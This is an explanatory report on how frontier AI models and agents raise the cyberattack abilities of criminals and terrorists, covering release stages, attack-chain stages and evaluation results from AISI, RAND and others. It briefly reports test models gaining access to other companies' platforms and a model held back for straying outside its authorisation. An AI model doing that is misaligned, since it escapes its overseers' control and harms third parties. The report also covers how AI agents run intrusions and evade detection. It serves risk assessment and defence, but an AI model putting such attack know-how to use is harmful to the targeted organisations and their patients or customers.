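# AI-Enabled Cyberattacks by Criminals and Terrorists, and the Risks of Releasing Early Frontier Models

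## The actors, the models and what an early release is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best of them can now find flaws in software, write code to exploit them, and carry out long stretches of a network intrusion without a person directing each step. These abilities are as useful to attackers as they are to the security teams that want them for defence.

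Breaking into a well-run organisation has usually taken a team to find a way in, write the code and move through the network without setting off an alarm. The concern is that a model could do much of this work cheaply, allowing criminals or terrorists who could never have assembled such a team to attack the same targets. The newest models add to this concern because new abilities tend to appear in them first, and developers have had the least time to test them and fit them with limits on misuse. More than 100 signatories raised the first of these concerns in an open letter, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, and named hospitals among the organisations that could soon be at risk.

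### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a payroll website might show a colleague's payslip to anyone who changes one digit in the page's address. An exploit is a means of using the flaw, such as a ten-line script that tries every number and saves every payslip. A patch is the vendor's update that fixes the flaw, in this case by making the site check who is requesting the payslip. Until a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day, whether the vendor does not know about it or has not finished the fix. Customers then still have to install the patch, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the usual delay at weeks to months.

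An intrusion usually happens in stages, and the attack chain is the sequence of those stages, from choosing a target to stealing, encrypting or destroying something. For example, a gang chooses a hospital, sends the reception desk a fake login page, signs in with the password it collects, gains administrator rights, copies the patient records and finally locks the servers with ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the gang can sell the victim the key.

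An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop. If a user asks which of 200 servers run outdated software, a chatbot explains how to find out, while an agent starts a scan, reads the output and keeps choosing commands until it has the list. ARTEX, a tool that the FBI warned about in November 2026, applies this approach to hacking. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), the FBI described it as an open-source platform (anyone may copy its code) that attackers use to automate several phases of an intrusion.

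Developers try to prevent such uses by training models to refuse some requests, monitoring accounts and banning offenders. They also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag or block the harmful ones. If a user asks for a working exploit against a particular hospital's server, a classifier can block the answer even when the model would have given it. Most of these safeguards depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run the model and alter it. Someone who runs a copy on a rented server has no account the developer can ban, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

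### Criminals, terrorists and states

AI companies mostly sort attackers by skill. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading developers, compared its members' danger thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found that most concern uplift to people with little training. Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than with the other means available. The thresholds are set at "significant" or "material" uplift, but the Forum concedes that nobody has settled what those words mean. It also says the companies generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-funded groups, though these may be able to do the most harm. Motive matters at least as much as skill to the risk from criminals and terrorists, because it affects which targets they choose and what risks they are willing to take.

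Profit-seeking criminals make money through ransom, fraud or the sale of stolen data. They range in skill from people who rent tools to gangs with their own programmers, and they can reinvest the proceeds of earlier crimes. They spend no more on an attack than they expect to get back, so they tend to choose many weak targets over one strong one. They worry less about discovery by the victim, which a ransom demand requires, than about arrest or losing the accounts and servers they work from.

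Terrorist groups use fear or destruction for political or ideological ends. Their attacks do not need to make money, so a target with nothing worth stealing, such as a waterworks, may suit them well. They have seldom had much hacking skill, and whatever money they have must also cover recruits, weapons and propaganda. Being discovered before an attack would ruin the plan, but afterwards a group may want the credit, so the threat of being identified deters it less than it deters a thief.

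States hack to spy, sabotage and prepare for war, and a few also hack to steal. They have the most skilled operators, and their budgets do not depend on any one operation succeeding. They can wait months inside a network. Being caught damages their diplomatic relations, so they hide their tracks and use intermediaries they can disown, but hackers who stay in their home country seldom stand trial.

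The Forum leaves open whether to worry more about uplift spread across a population of novices or uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack. Criminals fit the first pattern because they gain a great deal from a modest improvement across thousands of attempts, whereas a terrorist group might need only one success.

State operations are outside the main subject here, but they are still evidence of what the technology can do. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, exposed a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Just Security noted that the hacking tools were fairly unsophisticated and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. A criminal with an account could in principle get the same help, because Claude Code was a commercial product and a model's technical ability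 does not depend on who pays for it. Criminals and states sometimes share other tools too. The FBI found both cybercriminals and state-backed hackers using ARTEX, according to *Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar için FBI'dan önlem çağrısı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. But the operators' own skills, such as knowing which targets matter or noticing when the agent has gone wrong, do not come with the tool. A state case is therefore good evidence of what the tool can do but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it.

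### What people call "beta"

In software, "beta" loosely means "unfinished", and people use the word for very different kinds of release. The useful distinctions for security are who can use the model and whether the developer can withdraw it.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's own staff | Yes, at once |
| Outside testing | Evaluators who have an agreement with the developer | Yes, by closing their accounts |
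| Limited preview, or private beta | Partners and applicants whom the developer has approved | Yes, partner by partner, if it knows who is behind each account |
| Public beta | Anyone who signs up for a product with an "unfinished" label | Yes, though a banned user can try to register again |
| General availability | Any paying or registered customer | Yes, account by account; withdrawing the model altogether disrupts every customer |
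| Open-weight release | Anyone who has a copy of the parameters | No |

"Early release" here means any use of a model outside its developer's own staff before general availability, including outside testing, limited preview and public beta. Internal testing falls outside this definition but still carries risk. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published with that model, has a section on internal deployment. Some models never get past this stage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was not good enough at staying within the scope of its authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Keeping a model in-house controls who gives it instructions but does not by itself confine what it can reach. Bloomberg also mentioned a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic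 in which test versions had gained access to other companies' platforms online.

Outside evaluators may get a version of a model that is never released to customers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, switched off the cyber safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to measure the models' abilities, and it warned that the results do not describe the models in public use. Few people get this kind of access, but it gives them the model in its most dangerous form.

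Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known limited preview. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Just Security reported that at least one unauthorized group still got access through a vendor, which is why the table lists revocation as possible only when the users are known. Smaller products also go through this stage. In December 2025, OpenAI's Aardvark, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities and proposes patches, was in a private beta that developers had to apply to join.

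A developer can make a model generally available and still limit what it will do for users. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale to ordinary subscribers in November 2026, although it rates the model "Critical", its highest risk level, in cybersecurity. It tightened the default restrictions because of this rating, and admits that the model is therefore less useful for permitted security work than GPT-6 Astra was, according to Infobae, in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Versions of the same underlying model can also be at different release stages. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research, is available only to approved customers, according to International Business Times, in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

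An open-weight release cannot be undone. ARTEX, though a tool rather than a model, gives an idea of what a recall would look like. The original copy disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, but others had already copied and adapted it. International Business Times, in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, reported that researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet by early November, an unknown share of them in criminal hands. ARTEX connects to outside models, including services from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so those companies can close the accounts behind it when they find them. No company can do the same to someone running an open-weight model on their own machines.

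Anyone who stole a closed model's parameters could run it anywhere, much like an open model. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, and that assessors saw significant risks from state-sponsored hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, published by Daily Sabah, added that Reuters could not verify the report. Even where a company can revoke a customer's access, this prevents only future use, and the customer keeps any exploits the model has already written.

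### The warnings, and the order of events

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level on its scale. A model at that level can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. As evidence, OpenAI cited capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI also wrote that no single safeguard would be enough, and that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely hampering defenders.

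OpenAI gave these scores to its own models in a post that also promoted its security products, so they deserve some caution. Still, the forecast held up by OpenAI's own ratings, as the company rated a model above "High" within nine months. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios, for *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, that the main driver was models' ability to work for long periods, and that in a defended environment the resulting brute-force attacks "would be caught pretty easily". AISI has since watched two models take over a hardened simulated network, but no security team was monitoring it, so the experiment leaves Matin's claim largely untested. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the result is not evidence that a model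 could evade a capable security team.

The second warning came from governments. On 22 June, the NSA published *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a joint statement signed by the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They said that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They told executives to take unneeded systems off the internet, patch faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, restrict access and rehearse for a breach, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

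Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* that the agencies had warned that models capable of serious cyber harm were months from public availability. The official statement does not predict this; its "months" refer to how soon capabilities would change. The agencies named no model, country or terrorist group and gave no figures. Their statement is good evidence of how seriously six agencies took the matter in June 2026, but it adds little about who was likely to attack.

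The main events up to early December 2026 run as follows:

- 10 December 2025: OpenAI warned that its coming models could reach "High" cyber capability.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and kept it to selected partners.
- 22 June: the Five Eyes agencies issued their statement.
- September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the subject of InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), and restricted its advanced cyber features.
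- 5 November: OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.
- 13 November: the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.
- 17 November: OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale.
- 30 November: the FBI began a 90-day campaign to help American organisations defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, which Infosecurity Magazine described in *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.
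- 1 December: AISI published its test of the two Astra models, which had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

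## How AI helps at each stage of an attack

Before AI, few criminals could carry out a whole intrusion alone. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a non-governmental organisation, describes a market of specialists: access brokers break into networks and sell the access, developers write the malware (harmful software), and others steal the data. A gang that lacked one of these skills had to buy it from someone it could trust. AI helps such a gang by making the skill cheaper to buy or letting the gang do the work itself.

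### Where the costs lay

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, presents a method for finding the stages of an attack where reducing the work required would help attackers most. It uses a standard seven-stage chain: reconnaissance, weaponisation (building the harmful code or message), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the hacked machines), and the final theft or damage. The researchers identified seven common types of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated how long a Google specialist of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds.

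Weaponisation averaged about 36% of an attack's cost, reconnaissance 19%, and exploitation, the stage most people think of as hacking, about 10%. These figures are experts' guesses about famous attacks, several of them by states. An ordinary ransomware gang reuses malware it already has, so other stages may make up more of its costs.

The team also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, allowing 30 commands for each, and it solved 11. It mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. The team concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them do more. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary of the work, added that earlier tests had often neglected how attackers stay hidden and keep their access. The test results understate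 what newer models can do, since some have completed whole simulated intrusions, but Google DeepMind still uses the same method. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* frames cyber risk as how far a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack.

Later work also modelled the chance that an attack succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack using four quantities: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. In its models, AI raised the chance of success most for gaining initial access, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Reconnaissance was not among these steps, and the paper sometimes treated it as certain to succeed, for example where an attack could not begin without it. In those cases, if an attacker fails at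 reconnaissance, the model counts fewer attempts, and the quality of the reconnaissance affects the chance of success at other steps.

Murray and colleagues rightly call their figures illustrative, since language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates. Human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and they expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

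### The stages in order

During reconnaissance, someone attacking a hospital wants to know who runs its IT, which suppliers send it invoices and what software its public servers run. Much of this is on staff pages and in job adverts, but a person might need days to collect it. A model can read and summarise the same pages in minutes, which makes it practical to research a small clinic as carefully as a bank. The attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues studied included research on organisations' staff, infrastructure and known vulnerabilities. The attacker still has to choose the victim, and to notice when the model has mixed up two companies or relied on an out-of-date page.

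Deceiving people used to take language skills and time. A fraudster with poor German could not easily pass for a Munich accountant, and one with good German could write only so many personal messages a day. A model can write fluent messages for either of them and include details from the reconnaissance. Attackers have already used AI to improve business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Murray and colleagues estimated that 2025 models gave the largest gain to phishing by amateurs, though neither of the tests behind their estimates measures deception. The criminal still needs accounts to send messages from and a way to receive the money.

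An attacker who cannot trick anyone into giving them access can buy stolen passwords or search patiently for vulnerabilities the victim has not patched. Zero-days used to be beyond most criminals because finding one could take an expert months. Models can now search code for them, but some of their findings are wrong. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), about 30% of the findings at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false positives, though the rate fell once the company had adapted the model to its own systems. False positives burden attackers less than defenders in one respect, because an attacker can simply test the flaw, while a software maintainer has to read every report. But each failed attempt against a live server may leave a trace.

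Exploitation requires code that works on the victim's system. Beginners used to depend on programs written by more skilled hackers, and could do little when these failed. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code can write and run such programs on demand. Experience still helps in judging the result. Axios reported that XBOW, a security-testing company, found Claude Mythos less powerful at confirming that exploits worked, and prone to overstating how much its findings mattered in practice. If an exploit crashes the hospital's server instead of giving the attacker access, staff may start looking for an intruder.

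An intruder usually starts somewhere unimportant, such as a receptionist's computer, and has to move through the network. This requires knowing how organisations manage their accounts and spending hours reading output to find a password or a badly configured server. Models suit this work because it consists of many small decisions about text. The intruder must also stay hidden and keep access after the computer restarts. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding discovery, but about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that this was because hiding depended less on long sequences of error-free commands. A person still has to decide how much risk of discovery to accept.

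Attackers who reach a victim's files may have too many to sort quickly by hand. A hospital might hold millions, most of them useless for blackmail. Attackers have used AI to pick out sensitive documents and to automate copying from compromised email accounts. For ransomware, a model can also help write the program that encrypts the files. Gangs have an incentive to test the decryption key, because victims have little reason to pay a gang whose key is known to fail.

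The evidence on AI's role is thinnest for extortion, which is not a separate stage in the attack chain that Rodriguez and colleagues used. Language barriers and negotiators' time used to limit extortion. A model could draft the demand, estimate from stolen financial records what the victim can afford, and keep up many negotiations at once. Yet the simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study expected 2025 AI tools to hinder more than help gangs seeking large ransoms from big companies. People still have to decide whether to carry out a threat, and they risk arrest when they collect and launder the money.

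### How an agent system divides the work

Rodriguez and colleagues used the simplest kind of agent, a single model in a loop. This design becomes unwieldy in a long intrusion because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. One remedy is to replace older parts of the record with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs that used this method on a simulated corporate network, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

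Another remedy is to split the job between a planner and several workers, all of which may be copies of the same model. The planner keeps track of the overall goal and assigns subtasks. If the goal is the hospital's patient database, the planner might have one worker list the reachable machines and another look for accounts with access to the records. If the account search finds nothing but the list includes a backup server running old software, the planner sends a worker to examine the server and revises the plan again based on the result. Each worker may read thousands of lines of output, while the planner sees only a short report. However, a wrong report can mislead the planner for many steps.

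Using a planner to direct workers suits repetitive probing because the subtasks hardly depend on one another. The planner can assign workers the same small check for each of 5,000 organisations, run many checks at once and pursue only the few organisations that look promising. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fully autonomous attacks could run continuously against several targets, without waiting for an operator as human-assisted attacks must.

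Cheap probing also changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose a small clinic has a 5% chance of yielding a $20,000 ransom, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A gang would lose money if a skilled hacker spent a week on it. If an agent can make the attempt for $50, the clinic and thousands like it become worth attacking. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) gave the same reason for worrying about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government.

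An agent may not have to start an attack from the beginning. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. A victim that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could therefore give the next attacker a head start.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

The simulated network in those long runs, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. If the steps are independent and an agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². Raising *p* from 95% to 99% would look like a minor improvement on a test of single tasks, but it makes the chance of completing the whole attack nearly four times as high, up from about 19% to about 72.5%.

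Retries greatly increase an agent's chance of completing an attack chain. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tries at a step would complete fewer than one chain in a thousand if it had only one try per step. With three independent tries per step, it would get through each step 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and complete about 77% of chains.

Retries are less useful when someone is watching. Suppose the agent can try as often as it likes, but a share *a* of its failures sets off an alarm that ends the intrusion. Its chance of getting through each step is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*), which gives these chances of completing all 32 steps:

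| Success per try | One try per step | Retries, half of failures end the intrusion | Retries, one failure in five ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 2% | 21% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 85% | 94% |

This kind of monitoring stops nearly all the clumsy agents but few of the reliable ones. A security team may also notice actions that succeed, such as a receptionist's account opening the patient database at 3 a.m., and catching those would lower every figure in the table.

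The steps of a real attack also affect one another. A stolen administrator password can make the next ten steps easy, and Murray and colleagues note that a method for moving between machines that works once may work again. In an extreme case, an agent might handle every step on 95% of networks and none on the rest. Its success rate at each step would still be 95%, but it would complete 95% of chains instead of 19%. Alternative routes also raise the chance of getting in. If phishing works 30% of the time and an old server offers a way in 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time, provided the two are independent.

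Dependence between attempts can also hurt the attacker. If an agent fails because it does not understand a system, it will probably fail again for the same reason, so three attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, got stuck in loops.

These complications make it hard to estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds from the odds for each phase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance of taking over an organisation's central account system. Multiplying the odds for each phase gave 8.4%, while results from The Last Ones gave 60% for a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the gap may arise because the phase odds were 2025 estimates, while the 60% came from a newer model in a simulation. I would not trust either figure as a forecast for a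 defended company.

### Novices, experts and mass attacks

"Uplift" can mean that novices do what they could not do before, that experts work faster, or that one operator attacks many targets at once. Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and "volume uplift" as the same ratio for the total number of attempts. An expert who only saves time might show no efficacy uplift.

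The best evidence about novices would come from a trial that randomly assigns beginners to work with or without AI on tasks that most of them would otherwise fail. RAND ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which half of the 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. But the effects on whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them get started more than finish. Refusals also slowed participants down,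 and half of those with AI met at least one.

RAND's retest made this result look dated within months. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that required no real security knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the researchers stepped in only when a process froze. The retest did not test novices, and nobody was defending the systems. Still, it suggests that the 2025 trial measured how well people could use a chatbot's advice, and that an agent removes much of the need to follow advice.

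Studies also differ in whom they count as a novice. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied a beginner who was new to hacking contests but had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. Results for such a person may not apply to someone who has never used a command line.

Studies of how AI helps experts should measure how long they take to reach a correct result, including the time they spend checking the model's work. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a suitable design for studying reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each of 24 experts and 24 novices solved one challenge with a language model and one without, so the researchers could compare each person's performance with and without the model.

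Hacking contests involve more participants but allow weaker comparisons. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the AI teams had a 3.2-fold advantage in challenges solved overall but only a 1.7-fold advantage among the top 5%, where they worked 312% faster. The best people could already solve most of what the AI could, so they gained mainly in speed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they also kept an advantage on the hardest problems. Less experienced teams struggled to verify the AI's results. Unless the organisers assigned AI at random, some of the gap may reflect which teams chose to use it.

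To show that one operator is attacking many targets, investigators would need to trace the intrusions to that operator, through shared servers or an AI company's account records, and find out how many people were involved. A rise in total attacks would not be enough, because it could come from new criminals each attacking at the old rate. In the models by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. According to the simulated experts, a busier attacker would risk more police attention and need more infrastructure. An agent that breaks into networks removes neither problem.

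## What controlled tests show about attack ability

Testers can measure how well an agent breaks into computers by building a target and letting the agent attack it. Some targets are small puzzles, some are real programs with a known flaw, and some are simulated networks called cyber ranges. Scores on all three have climbed steeply since 2025, and the newest models have fully solved several tests. But few of these targets had any active defence, so the scores are a better guide to what a model can do undisturbed than to how it would fare against a company watching for intruders.

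### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model gets tools for running commands and has to exploit a weakness to reach hidden text, called the flag. For example, an online shop might show the flag on its administrator's order page, and the model has to forge an administrator's login to see it. An attempt succeeds if the model submits the right text, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts without anyone judging how skilful they were.

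AISI grades its puzzles from non-expert to expert level. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete any expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time. AISI averaged this result over five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

By the end of April 2026, AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 tasks, as summarised in *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Digital Today reported a success rate of 71.4% on the hardest tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than this gap, so these scores don't show which model is better. GPT-5.5 also took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. This is only one task,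 though, and AISI has found that models still struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

A puzzle leaves out much of an attacker's work. It is guaranteed to contain a flaw, while a real attacker can waste days on a system that has none. The model doesn't have to move between machines or avoid detection either. AISI also says that its own expert puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may chain dozens of steps across many machines.

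### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI uses short, self-contained tasks like these to estimate how fast models are improving. It assigns each task a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

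AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would solve 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in AISI's test suite. The model itself may take much more or less time than the expert. AISI also calculates the task length for 50% success, but the 80% figure is more useful for judging long attacks, where small failure rates add up over many steps.

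AISI then fits an exponential curve to the task lengths of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, the same pace that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave for some areas of AI performance. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute task length would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower pace and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

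Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI has said it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, and it has not replaced the 4.7-month figure. Part of the reason is that the suite has too few tasks that are hard for these models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. When a model solves all the longest tasks, testers cannot tell at what length it would start to fail.

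That limit, 2.5 million tokens per task, keeps results comparable between old and new models but understates what the new ones can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The measure therefore shows the pace of change better than it shows how long a task the latest models can handle.

The pace looks fairly solid up to February, since leaving out any one model moves the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a research nonprofit that tests models on programming. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. The similar growth in the two fields fits that view. If it is right, a developer could not keep a model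 harmless simply by leaving hacking out of its training.

### Exploit-writing benchmarks

In an exploit-writing benchmark, the model gets a real program with a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit for it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The best outcome for an attacker is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code they choose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. A model can also score points for less severe results, so its overall score may look better than its record of complete exploits.

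A model's score can depend heavily on which vulnerabilities a test uses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, it reported 42.4%. The score on the rebuilt version may be lower because the model had met some of the older flaws, or their patches, during training, or because the newer flaws are harder. The 39.0% is the more relevant score for a criminal who wants to attack a flaw that a vendor announced last week.

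These benchmarks leave out the steps before and after the exploit. An attacker still has to get a victim to open a page containing the code, and Chrome limits what that code can reach, so taking over the whole computer usually requires a second exploit. The benchmarks also don't show whether the model could have found the flaw without help.

Some outside evidence supports a large gain in attack ability. Irregular, a security laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, solved 34 (15%). The successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that no attack succeeded against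 a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's results support a narrower claim than the one OpenAI makes about Astra. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's specialists also reported an exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. The two accounts could both be right, since the groups ran separate tests on different targets and "well-protected" can describe a wide range of systems. However, the broader claim comes from the company that sells the model.

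### Simulated networks

On a cyber range, the model gets a starting point in a simulated network and a goal, such as control of the administrator's account. Testers check whether it reaches the goal and may also count the steps it completes. This test is much closer to a real intrusion because the model has to work out which machines matter, keep track of stolen passwords and recover from its mistakes.

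The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, simulates an attack on a small company's network, from reconnaissance to takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave the network weak defences and a route through it, and the model starts with access to it. In March 2026 the NCSC wrote that no public model had completed a full simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the best models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half the attack in eighteen months, and that a full attempt cost about £65. The models did worst at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once.

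Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones a few weeks later, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 reported in *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*. By July, the strongest closed models were succeeding in six or seven of every ten attempts.

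Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two Mythos versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative about progress because it also counts the steps completed in failed runs.

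AISI's Cooling Tower range provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. It covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed little about how it would handle industrial controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. GPT-5.5 did not complete it. AISI concluded that a large jump in ability does not always come with a new model name. A tester's report on a preview may therefore be out of date before the preview ends.

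### Real web applications and mixed networks

Researchers at Fudan University in China built *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public alternative to AISI's ranges, which are not open to everyone. It requires more searching than The Last Ones, which has a fixed route. The benchmark's web part contains 110 vulnerabilities, some of them zero-days, in 15 real web applications. At the hardest setting, the model gets only the application's address and must find hidden pages, work out what input they accept and exploit them.

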